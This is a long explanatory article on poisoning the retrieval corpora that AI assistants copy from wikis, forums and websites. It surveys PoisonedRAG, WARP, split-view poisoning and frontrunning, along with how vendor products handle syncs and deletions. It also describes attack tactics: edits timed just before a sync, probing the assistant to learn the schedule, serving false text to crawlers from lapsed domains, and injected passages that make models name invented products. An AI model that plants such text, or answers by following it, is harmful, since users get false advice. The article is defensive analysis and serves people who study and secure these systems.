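# Poisoning of retrieval corpora that are synced from outside sources

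## How a retrieval corpus is kept in sync with outside sources

In corpus poisoning, an attacker places false or malicious text in the collection of documents that an AI assistant answers from, and the text then turns up in the assistant's answers. Many of these collections are copied from outside sources, such as a wiki, a public website, a forum or a partner's product feed. The company stores the copy in its own database and refreshes it on a schedule, often every night. Someone who can edit the original can therefore change the assistant's answers without breaking into the company's systems.

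These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches relevant text from the collection, or corpus, and gives it to a language model along with the user's question. Operators use RAG because a model's training data ends at some date and leaves out private or specialised material. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026), a paper on testing such systems, treats the corpus as an integral part of the system and not as static training data. A change to the corpus can change the system's answers even if the model does not change.

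### From a document to an answer

The system must index the corpus before it can answer questions. It splits each document into passages, also called chunks, and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. It stores the embeddings in a database, where passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a public assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a data archive. Its software splits documents at headings, then into passages of up to 2,000 characters, each overlapping the last by 400, so a page of 8,000 characters becomes about five passages. A sentence in an overlap appears in two passages, so editing it may change both.

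Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, give a formal account of what happens when a question comes in. The corpus is a set D of texts T₁ to T_d. An encoder f_Q turns the question Q into an embedding, and an encoder f_T (sometimes the same one) does so for each text. Every text gets a score

S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ)),

where Sim is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity. The retriever passes the k highest-scoring texts, the top-k, to the model, which writes its answer with those texts in its prompt. The score measures how close a text is to the question. It does not measure whether the text is true.

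Working systems refine the basic search. The protein help desk first collects the 30 closest passages and then picks eight, marking down any that resemble those already picked so that the model does not get eight versions of the same paragraph. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search, because embeddings often miss exact identifiers such as equipment names. Each search returns 100 candidates. The system merges the two lists, and another model re-ranks the best 50.

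### One sync, step by step

A sync is a job that applies a source's additions, changes and deletions to the corpus. It runs on a timer or when an operator starts it. It first identifies what has changed, since re-reading and re-embedding everything is slow and expensive.

The easiest way to detect a change is to check a timestamp. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* describes how Azure AI Search, a search service that companies use for RAG, compares each file's last-modified time with its own record. The indexer may miss a deleted file that someone restores, because restoring it does not change the timestamp. Websites can supply a similar date, "lastmod", in their sitemaps, which are machine-readable lists of pages. Wikis number every revision of a page, so a sync job can compare the latest number with the one it stored last time. A more robust method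 is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the content that change whenever the content does. Both the Argonne system and the protein help desk compare new hashes with stored ones. A hash does not rely on the source to record changes correctly, but computing it requires reading the content.

None of these tests can tell a good edit from a bad one, so the sync job copies a malicious edit into the corpus like any other change.

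Next the job fetches the changed documents and extracts their text. It usually reads databases through a programming interface. For the laboratory's internal wikis, Sainju and colleagues use a crawler that follows links between pages and attachments and discards navigation text. PDF files need conversion, ideally with tables and headings intact. The model later receives the extracted text, which may differ from what a person sees on the page. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one attack toolkit that hides its text in this part of the process.

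The job then splits and embeds the new text and replaces the old. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting every passage that carries the document's identifier before inserting the new ones, so that no outdated passages remain. It also recommends storing a version number and an indexing time with each passage. An operator can then find out which version the model was given and restore an earlier one from the source, if the source has kept it. The protein help desk's software instead rebuilds the whole index in a separate table whenever any hash changes, then swaps that table with the live one in one step.

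Deletions are harder to sync than additions or edits because a deleted page leaves nothing to fetch. To detect one, the sync job needs a complete list of what the source now contains. A full sync goes through the entire source, so it can find missing pages. An incremental sync handles only what has changed since the last run, and whether it detects deleted pages depends on the product.

### Schedules and deletions in widely used products

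Sync arrangements differ considerably between vendors. The table draws on the vendors' own documentation: AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, Google Cloud's *Index and refresh web pages using sitemaps*, and Microsoft's pages about Azure AI Search and the connectors that feed outside content to its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Vendor | Product | What starts a sync | What happens to a deleted document |
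|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock knowledge bases | The operator, in the console or through an API call | The next sync removes it |
| Microsoft | Copilot connectors | A timer | It stays until the next full crawl |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Search (files in Azure Storage) | A timer or the operator | It stays, unless the operator set a deletion policy before the first run |
| Google Cloud | Agent Search with a sitemap | A daily check of the sitemap | It goes once its address leaves the sitemap, if the sitemap mode is "Exact" |

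In Microsoft's Copilot connectors, the type of sync affects how long malicious content stays in the index. Microsoft states that an incremental crawl "Doesn't handle deletions", so items deleted from the source remain in the index. For Confluence, a company wiki product, Microsoft lists default settings of an incremental crawl every 15 minutes and a full crawl every day. An edited page is therefore due to be copied within 15 minutes, while a deleted page can still be used in answers for about a day. Administrators can also schedule crawls as rarely as every fourth week, according to Microsoft, and a deleted page could then remain for 28 days. If the source's editors undo a malicious edit, the next incremental crawl picks up the change, but a malicious page that they delete stays in the index until the next full crawl.

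In Azure AI Search, documents that disappeared from the source before the operator set up a deletion policy stay in the index, even if the operator later adds the policy and resets the indexer. Microsoft suggests building a new index in that case.

Google's product checks the sitemap daily but reloads pages listed as unchanged only every 14 days, so a correction made without updating the "lastmod" date could take up to two weeks to reach the index. If the sitemap mode is "Discovery", removing a page from the sitemap does not remove it from the index. According to Google Cloud's *Refresh web pages using automatic and manual refresh*, Google removes the page only when a crawl of its address returns an error code.

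Disconnecting a source also doesn't always remove its text. In Google's product, deleting a sitemap leaves all of its pages in the index; to remove them, the operator must empty the sitemap and wait 48 hours before deleting it. AWS lets operators choose between "Delete" and "Retain", and under "Retain" the embedded passages remain after the data source is deleted. An operator who disconnects a partner's compromised feed may therefore keep serving the compromised text.

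### Copies and live lookups

Some assistants keep no copy of the source and instead query it, or a web search engine, when the user asks a question. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* distinguishes "synced" connectors, which copy content into an index, from "federated" ones, which fetch it at question time. Bhatia (2026) announced the general release of federated connectors in May 2026. The Argonne assistant uses both methods. It indexes eight sources and refreshes them daily, but it makes live queries to a ninth, the archive of instrument readings, because those values change continuously.

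A malicious edit and its correction both affect a live lookup at once, but they can reach a copy only when it syncs. An edit made and corrected between two syncs never reaches the corpus, while one that is in place at the moment of copying stays at least until the next sync. A copy can therefore be safer or more dangerous than a live lookup, depending on timing. Its clear advantage for the defender is that an operator can inspect, delay or refuse a change after fetching a page and before using it. Live web search can also be out of date, because search engines work from their own indexes. Google's basic website search for companies, for instance, is only as fresh as Google Search.

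### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this setting can write to a source but cannot write to the index, alter the model or change the user's prompt. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed 135 works on RAG security, consider it central to the field that manipulating outside content is enough to steer what the system generates.

Research papers usually start after this step, with text that is already in the corpus. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a few texts for each target question but cannot read the corpus or query the language model. The attacker may or may not have access to the retriever's internals, and such access is realistic where the operator uses a publicly available retriever. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes that the attacker can add only one document per question and cannot change or delete existing documents. It leaves open whether any particular deployment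 would give an attacker that access.

For a synced corpus, these assumptions overstate what an attacker can do in one respect, because a real edit has to survive the source's own editors, the crawl and the text extraction before it reaches the corpus. They also understate it, because they only let the attacker add text. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, the corpus grows from D to D ∪ Γ, where Γ is the set of malicious texts. Someone editing a wiki can also overwrite the paragraph that contains the correct answer, which removes from D the text that would have competed with the false answer. Success rates from these studies are therefore poor predictors of how often an edit to a live wiki would succeed, and they could be too high or too low.

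Attackers get write access in different ways. An outsider uses access that is open to everyone, such as a free wiki account, a forum post or their own website. In a trusted-source compromise, the attacker takes over a publisher, account or signing key that the corpus operator already relies on, so the malicious text arrives under a familiar name. An insider already has legitimate access. For a corpus built from internal wikis and staff chat, as much of Argonne's is, insiders and stolen staff accounts are the main concern. Checks on who made an edit work best against outsiders.

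Attackers also differ in their aims. Most want the assistant to give a particular wrong answer. Zou and colleagues mention biased product recommendations and false reports that a company faces bankruptcy. Others want it to refuse legitimate questions or to leak protected documents. An attack may target one question chosen in advance or every future question about a brand or topic.

The planted text can be a false fact or a hidden instruction. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the false fact is that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and the model repeats it because the retrieved text supports it. A hidden instruction tells the model what to output whenever a certain question comes up. Zou and colleagues consider instructions the weaker method against RAG, because an instruction alone is not written to rank highly for the question and because earlier studies had reliably detected injected instructions.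 A false sentence in an ordinary article lacks the recognizable form of an instruction. Attackers can also combine the two, and Xu and colleagues list attacks that plant commands inside corpus documents.

Research on defending stored content has lagged behind research on attacking it. In Xu and colleagues' review, 42 of the 64 attack papers involve poisoning stored content before retrieval, while only four of the 56 defence papers deal mainly with the integrity of the corpus. The exact ratio means little because the reviewers chose the papers and gave each a single main label, but the imbalance is large.

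### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a company that makes home routers runs a support assistant whose corpus is a copy of a public community wiki. The wiki has 50,000 pages, and anyone with a free account can edit them. Volunteers watch for vandalism and undo what they find, and a revision history records who changed what and when.

Every night at 02:00, a job compares the wiki's revision numbers with those it stored the night before. It fetches the pages that have changed, extracts their text, splits it into passages, and replaces the old passages with the new ones. It also removes the passages of deleted pages. Nobody at the company reads the changes before they go live. The corpus holds about 250,000 passages, or about five per page, and the model receives eight for each question.

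Microsoft offers a connector that copies wikis built on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, into Copilot's index and updates the copies through periodic crawls. It covers only articles, categories and files, so it leaves out the talk pages where editors dispute doubtful claims.

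## How an outside edit gets into the corpus

To get false text into a synced corpus, an attacker has to change a page that the sync job reads, and the change has to still be there when the job runs. An edit to the router company's wiki gets into the corpus unless a volunteer undoes it before the 02:00 sync.

### Ways to write to a source

An open wiki gives an attacker the most control, because an editor can overwrite other people's text as well as add to it. Forums and comment threads give less control. On Reddit, for example, a user can reply to a post but cannot alter what someone else wrote, so the genuine answers stay in the thread and compete with the false one. But users can edit their own posts, so an attacker can publish something harmless, wait for replies, and then insert the false text. A sync job that looks for changed pages will then fetch the thread again.

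Strangers can't edit an ordinary website, but they may be able to buy its domain name. The owner must pay periodically to renew the name. If the owner stops paying, anyone can register it and decide what every page under it contains. The sync job still has the old address on its list, so it fetches the new owner's text. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that attackers already exploit lapsed domains. They have bought the domains of defunct banks and of sites that hosted JavaScript libraries to serve malware or steal user data.

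An attacker can also go through a publisher that is still in business, by breaking into its website, pressuring its owner or altering unencrypted traffic in transit. Carlini and colleagues mention all of these methods but did not measure how often they would work. They take more skill or money than a wiki edit, but the text arrives from the usual address, and there may be no volunteers watching for it.

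### Finding a page that many questions lead to

Write access to a page is of little use to an attacker if the retriever rarely returns that page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied how an attacker might choose a page that is returned often. Their targets were deep-research agents, which break a user's question into several web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. In their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), the attacker adds a short text to a page that the agents already use. The study tested live web search with simulated edits and did not include a sync job or a stored corpus.

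The researchers measured how often a page comes up across related questions, which they call its recurrence. For an agent A, a page u and a set of related questions Q, it is

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} 1[u ∈ R_A(q)],

where R_A(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question q. The term in the sum is 1 if u is among those pages and 0 if it is not. A page that comes up for 8 of 11 related questions has a recurrence of 8/11, or about 73%.

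The questions covered subjects such as restaurants, investments and cancelling a subscription, where people often want other users' advice and manipulation could be profitable. The researchers began with 230 questions on 199 topics and had a language model write ten rephrasings of each. They then filled in different cities and products, which brought the total to 4,334. From these they drew 11 groups of related questions at random, 176 questions in all, and ran them through three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

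Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from platforms where users write the content, mostly Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. STORM retrieved 163 of these recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. Two questions is a low bar for calling a page recurring, and the researchers chose subjects where community advice matters, so these figures do not describe web questions in general. For weight-loss supplements, the agents found at most one recurring page, probably because health authorities' websites dominate the results.

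The researchers chose the user-written page that each agent had retrieved most often for a topic. Whenever that page came up, a program between the agent and the search engine added a sentence of about 13 words promoting a product or service that does not exist. The researchers published nothing on the live web. In one run, the sentence recommended an invented Mexican restaurant and appeared to come from a thread in a subreddit about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the thread.

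No report named an invented product unless the agent had received the altered text. The overall success rate is therefore a product of two probabilities,

Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E],

where E means that the agent received the altered text and M means that its report named the product. The researchers ran the test in two forms. In one, the agent saw only the short snippet that a search engine shows under each result, and the attacker altered one page. In the other, the agent read full Reddit threads, and the attacker added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads.

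| Agent | What the attacker altered | Agent received the altered text | Report named the product (all runs) | Report named the product (runs where the agent received the text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One search snippet | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | One search snippet | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | One search snippet | 57% | 22% | 38% |
| Co-STORM | Three full threads | 36% | 19% | 53% |
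| STORM | Three full threads | 76% | 31% | 41% |
| OmniThink | Three full threads | 62% | 18% | 30% |

The paper's abstract presents 38–51% as the share of all reports that cite the altered text, but in the detailed results it is the share of reports that name the product when the agent received the altered snippet. For full threads, the equivalent range is 30–53%, even though the added text made up at most 4% of what the agents read. Over all runs, the rates are 22–37% for one snippet and 18–31% for three threads.

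Very short additions worked less well. For the topic of cancelling an internet service, the agents usually cited a page with eight added words but named the product in only 15–43% of reports. At around 20 words, Co-STORM and STORM were at or near their highest rates. The subject also mattered. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in every run where it received the text, but it never named an invented cryptocurrency.

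Some choices in the study worked against the attacker, such as placing the text at the end of the thread, where software that shortens long pages may cut it off. Other choices helped the attacker. The researchers picked target pages from the agents' search logs, but an outsider attacking a closed product would have to guess them from search results or citations. The researchers also assumed the text would stay online and did not test how long moderators would leave it there. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder or easier to mislead.

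The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without publishing false text, so they only counted how often the agents cited user-written pages. These pages accounted for 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. An assistant's exposure therefore depends a good deal on how its makers select sources.

The study's method for choosing a page is its most useful part for a synced corpus. Rephrased questions lead to the same few pages because those pages match the subject, and a retriever that compares embeddings should behave similarly. If the router assistant shows its citations, an attacker can ask it twenty versions of a question about resetting a password and note which wiki page it cites most often.

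The rates at which agents received the altered text depend on how a search engine ranks the whole web, so they do not carry over to a company's corpus, which is smaller and ranked differently. The rates at which reports named the product are somewhat more informative, especially OmniThink's 30% for full threads. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and gives the model the three closest to each section of its report, much like top-k retrieval. But it writes long reports from several searches, while a support assistant usually gives a short answer from one search.

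An operator could exclude any source that the public can edit. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such platforms, the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports, as graded by another model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score reflects little of what first-hand advice adds. The router company syncs the community wiki because its users have solved problems that the manual leaves out, and a ban would remove those solutions from the corpus.

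### Manipulation outside the laboratory

404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, a class of compounds that companies market for fitness and longevity. The moderators wrote that companies were using the subreddit to get into the answers of AI search engines. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) dates their announcement to late May 2026.

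Zhang and colleagues write that communities reported these attacks and changed their moderation after an early version of the paper became public. However, r/biohackers appears to have acted before then. 404 Media reported the ban a week before it covered the study in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, and the reporter said on the outlet's podcast that the Cornell researchers contacted him after reading about the ban. If the ban did come first, it is independent evidence of the problem, because the moderators were not reacting to the study.

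One of the moderators gave 404 Media an example in which someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. The thread contained no link to the app on its first day. After it had attracted comments, the author edited the post to add one, saying that people kept asking about the app. The moderator, who eventually deleted the thread, believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

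The moderators inferred the companies' motives from the posts, and their reports do not show that any chatbot changed its answer as a result. Zhang and colleagues estimated the possible effect in another simulation, using 460 questions adapted from subreddits about supplements and similar compounds. Co-STORM received the altered text in 99 runs and named a nonexistent compound in 46, or 10% of the 460 questions. The rate was lower than in the main experiment, probably because the questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same page.

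Text can also do damage when nobody aimed it at an AI system. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, and other editors took more than a decade to discover them. Any corpus copied from Chinese Wikipedia in that period would probably have included some of them, and syncing more often would not have helped.

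These cases document false text in sources and, for the pizza joke, in an answer from a search product. None shows a malicious edit passing through a scheduled sync into a company's stored corpus. To establish that, an investigator would need the source's revision history and the operator's record of what each sync copied.

### Changing a page after someone has approved it

Carlini and colleagues described two attacks that depend on timing. They demonstrated both for training datasets, but the weaknesses come from copying outside content, so a synced retrieval corpus has them too.

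In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a web address serves after someone has checked it. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions. The publisher looks at the images once, and everyone who later uses the list downloads them from the original websites. If a domain has expired in the meantime, whoever buys it controls what those users receive.

To see how common this is, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired only if lookups from two data centres failed in both May and August 2022. Expired domains had hosted 0.29% of the images in one dataset from 2022 and 6.5% in one from 2010. In every dataset, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a widely used collection of about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000.

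New datasets had the same problem. On the day one of them was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Compiling the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some domains had lapsed during that time.

The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded the images. They logged the requests without serving any images, and identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To check whether someone had already used the method, they searched for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. They found one match in one dataset, a domain owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. These results are reasonable evidence against large-scale abuse of those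 two datasets up to 2022, but we can infer little from them about retrieval corpora, which companies rarely publish.

The percentages matter less for retrieval than for training, because someone attacking an assistant may need only one lapsed site that answers the question they are targeting. Suppose the router company also syncs a retired engineer's website about antennas, which an employee read and approved three years ago. If the domain lapses, the sync job will copy whatever the new owner puts there. The new owner can leave false text up permanently, so the timing of the sync hardly matters. Carlini and colleagues proposed checking each download against a stored hash of the approved content. This works well for images that should stay the same, but less well for pages that the operator syncs because they change.

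Unlike a wiki editor, a domain's owner can also serve different pages to different visitors. The researchers' server log recorded when each request arrived and which software claimed to have sent it, and one popular download tool accounted for 77% of the traffic. The new owner of the antenna site could use the same kind of information to recognise the company's sync job and give it the false text. Human visitors would still get the old pages, so an employee who opened the site in a browser would see nothing wrong.

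### Editing a page just before the copy

The second attack, frontrunning, can work even if the attacker's edit is soon reverted. Wikipedia publishes full copies of its text, called dumps, so that people don't have to crawl the live site. If a false sentence is on a page when the dump process reaches it, the sentence stays in that dump permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later.

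At the time of the study, English Wikipedia produced a dump on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several processes divided the articles among themselves and worked through them in numerical order, which took nearly a day. An attacker therefore had to predict when a process would reach one particular article. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the start time of each dump, and the processes ran at almost the same speed every time. The researchers could therefore estimate the copy time of article i as

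tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the new dump and the part in brackets is how long the previous dump took to reach the article. If it took nine hours last time, it should take about nine hours again.

The dumps do not record when the process copied each article, so the researchers reconstructed those times from the edits. If a dump includes an edit made at 14:10 but not the next edit to the same article, made at 18:00, the process must have copied the article between those times. Neighbouring articles narrow the range because each process copies articles in order. The researchers fitted a straight line through the ranges to estimate a time for every article. These estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the following dump were within about 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed.

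The researchers also estimated how long a bad edit survives. To avoid vandalising Wikipedia, they searched 18 months of existing edits, up to June 2022, for standard phrases that editors use when they undo something. They assumed each reversal applied to the edit immediately before it. Editors undid half of these edits within five minutes, but 35% lasted more than half an hour, 32% more than an hour and about 10% more than a day. The sample contains only edits that somebody eventually undid. A plausible false number in a technical article might last much longer or never be noticed.

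More recent data also has many slow corrections. A query of March 2026 data from all Wikimedia wikis found that 55% of reversals came within 48 hours and 13% took more than a year (xcollazo, 2026, *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*). The query counted every return of a page to an earlier version, whatever the reason, so its figures cover more than vandalism and are not comparable with the older ones.

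With the copy times and the survival times, Carlini and colleagues could estimate how often the attack would work. An edit fails if it comes after the copy, and it also fails if it comes so early that someone undoes it first. For N articles, the share of successful edits is at least

A(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − p_rev(t̂ᵢ + a; tᵢ^high)) · (1 − 1[t̂ᵢ + a > tᵢ^low]).

Here t̂ᵢ is the predicted copy time, and a shifts all the edits earlier or later by the same amount. The true copy time lies between tᵢ^low and tᵢ^high. The first factor is the chance that nobody undoes the edit before the latest possible copy time. The second is 1 if the edit comes no later than the earliest possible copy time and 0 otherwise. The best value of a gave 0.065, or 6.5% of articles.

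The estimate is cautious because an edit counts only if it is in place for the whole uncertain period. It also allows only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again. On the other hand, the researchers chose the best value of a with hindsight, and anyone who tried to edit 6.5% of Wikipedia would run into account blocks and edit limits. These restrictions matter less to someone who wants to change a single article, so the 6.5% is better read as a low estimate of the average chance that one well-timed edit succeeds.

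Smaller Wikipedias were often easier to attack. Of the 35 other languages in the study, 22 had higher rates than English. The median for those languages was 8.2% and the maximum 25.3%. A small wiki takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so its copy times are easier to predict. The router company's wiki is small too, and its job starts at the same time every night.

### What has changed in Wikipedia's dumps

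Wikimedia has changed how it publishes dumps since the study. In January 2026 it decided to drop the mid-month dump and to publish files from a new system beside the old ones, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now marks the old text dumps as deprecated and directs users to the new files.

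The old system took pages from the wiki one after another. The new one produces its files from a separate internal table of the wikis' content, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. An attacker would have to predict when a revision enters that table and when the export reads it. The 2022 measurements cover neither, so the prediction method may not work for the new files.

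The attack may still work on one of the old system's jobs, "pages-articles", which produces the text of articles without their full history. In the discussion of the January decision on Wikimedia Phabricator, a developer wrote that there was no plan to remove the job, after a commenter had said that several of their automated tools use its file. The file now appears once a month, so an attacker has fewer chances, but a false sentence that gets into it stays in the latest copy for about a month instead of two or three weeks. Neither change keeps out an edit that is still on the page when the copy is made.

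### How long a bad edit stays in the answers

To see the effect of the sync schedule, suppose that an attacker makes a false edit to the router company's wiki at a random time and a volunteer undoes it 30 minutes later. The nightly job copies the edit only if 02:00 falls within those 30 minutes, a chance of about 2% (30 minutes out of 24 hours). If the job does copy it, the assistant can use the false text until the next run, 24 hours later. The figures in this part are arithmetic for a hypothetical case and do not come from a study.

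With hourly syncs, the chance that the job copies the edit rises to 30 minutes out of 60, or 50%, but the false text then stays for only one hour. If s is the time for which the edit survives on the wiki and T is the time between syncs, and s is no longer than T, the expected exposure window is

(s/T) · T = s.

The expected exposure is 30 minutes under both schedules because the length of the interval cancels out. A live lookup, which always reads the current page, would also expose users for 30 minutes. Expected exposure still equals the time an edit stays up when the edit outlasts the interval. If an edit stays up for 30 hours and syncs are nightly, there is a 75% chance that one sync copies it and a 25% chance that two do, so the average exposure is 30 hours.

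An attacker who knows the schedule is much more likely to get false text into the corpus. An edit made at 01:59 is on the page when the job starts, and a volunteer who removes it at 02:29 is too late to keep it out of that night's copy. The false text then stays in the corpus for 24 hours.

| Time between syncs | When the attacker edits | Chance that the job copies the edit | Exposure if copied | Expected exposure |
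|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | At random | About 2% | 24 hours | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | At random | 50% | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | Just before the sync | Almost 100% | 24 hours | Almost 24 hours |
| 1 hour | Just before the sync | Almost 100% | 1 hour | Almost 1 hour |

More frequent syncing helps mainly against timed edits. With hourly syncs, an attacker would have to repeat the edit 24 times to keep false text in the corpus for a whole day, and each attempt gives volunteer editors another chance to notice and block the account. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles into a dump in random order, or holding new text back for a time, so that an attacker cannot rely on a brief edit.

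The attacker can learn the schedule without inside knowledge, for example by making a harmless correction to an obscure wiki page and asking the assistant about it every hour until the answer changes. Two or three tests would show that updates arrive at night, and more could narrow down the time. If the volunteers live in the same part of the world, most of them are asleep at 02:00, so an edit timed for the sync would probably also last longer on the wiki.

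The calculation assumes that the job reads all changed pages at the same moment and replaces their passages instantly. It also assumes that the next sync picks up the correction, which isn't always true. With Microsoft's default settings for Confluence, for example, a new malicious page that someone deletes after half an hour would stay in the index for about 12 hours on average, because additions sync every 15 minutes and deletions only once a day. The calculation also treats all hours alike, although more people ask a support assistant for help during the day than at night.

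The largest simplification is the fixed survival time of 30 minutes. If the volunteers on the router wiki were as quick as the editors in the Wikipedia sample, they would undo half of the bad edits within five minutes, and a nightly sync would copy very few of those. But one in ten would last more than a day, and the sync would copy all of them, even if the attacker didn't know the schedule. These slow cases alone would add at least 2.4 hours (10% of 24 hours) to the average exposure from a randomly timed edit. A small community is likely to be slower than Wikipedia's, particularly on pages that few people read.

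## What a poisoned passage must do to change an answer

A false passage in the corpus has no effect until someone asks a question that retrieves it. Even then, the model may base its answer on the other retrieved passages. In 2024, Zou and colleagues expressed these two hurdles as conditions that a malicious text must meet, and later researchers have mostly built on them.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

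In their attack, PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a wrong answer Rᵢ for each one. The attacker then looks for the set Γ of malicious texts that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ],

where E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the top-k for question Qᵢ after the attacker has added Γ to the corpus D. The whole expression is the attack success rate.

An attacker who can't see the corpus or query the model can't solve this directly. Zou and colleagues therefore write each malicious text P separately and require two things of it:

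- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The text is in the top-k for the target question.
- Generation condition: LLM(Q; {P}) = R. The model gives the attacker's answer when P is the only text it receives.

The first condition is necessary, because a text outside the top-k never reaches the model. The second is more of a rule of thumb, because it doesn't account for the other retrieved passages. A text that makes the model give the attacker's answer when it is the only passage may fail to do so alongside four unpoisoned passages.

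The two conditions can also conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but it contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two parts, one for each condition. Another language model writes the first part, a statement of about 30 words meant to mislead the model that answers the question. The second part is meant to get the passage retrieved. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, this part is the target question. An attacker with access to the retriever's internals can instead calculate which word substitutions would raise the similarity score.

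The researchers also tested each part separately on Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions with answers in Wikipedia. Copies of the question alone filled the top five, but the model gave the wrong answer in only 3% of cases. The false statements alone made up 48% of the top five, and the model gave the wrong answer in 69% of cases. With both parts together, it gave the wrong answer in 97%.

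The 69% is probably the most relevant of these figures for an open wiki, because the attack required no knowledge of how retrieval works. A plausible false paragraph about the right subject already meets much of the retrieval condition. On the other two datasets, the false statements alone succeeded for 57% and 100% of questions. However, all of these tests used five malicious texts per question, which is a lot to place in a wiki.

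### What five texts per question achieved

The other datasets were HotpotQA, with about 5.2 million texts, also from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, with about 8.8 million texts from web pages. The first dataset had about 2.7 million texts. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset, each with a single factual answer, and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question. The retriever passed five texts to the model.

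When the attacker had no access to the retriever and the model was Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded for 97% of questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across all eight models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. When the researchers repeated the test on a copy of English Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words, the rates were 94–100%.

The attack also succeeded 79–93% of the time when users phrased the question differently from the attacker. Its success rate was 73–87% in two more elaborate RAG designs that assess retrieved text before relying on it, and 52–72% against an agent that could search several times before answering.

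These rates are high partly because the attacker added five texts and the retriever returned five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the texts that reached the model were malicious, so the model rarely had a legitimate passage to compare them with. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether a model repeats a claim that nearly all its sources make. When the researchers retrieved more than five texts, the extra ones were legitimate and the success rate fell.

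The scoring could also overstate the attack's success, because it counted any output that contained the wrong answer, even if the output rejected that answer. When the researchers checked the outputs by hand, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, and most of the other rates changed by less.

Getting five texts into the top five is harder in a synced wiki than in these experiments. Someone targeting the router assistant would have to add similar text to several pages, and volunteers would be more likely to notice. Some systems, such as the protein help desk, also mark down passages that resemble those already chosen, so choosing one near-copy would lower the ranking of the others.

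### Why one passage can be enough

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limited the attacker to one text per question. To estimate how many correct passages that text would compete with, they took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had a model judge which of the five retrieved passages supported the correct answer. Most questions had fewer than three such passages, and only a few had four. A single false passage therefore often competes with one or two correct ones, while the rest of the top five are about something else.

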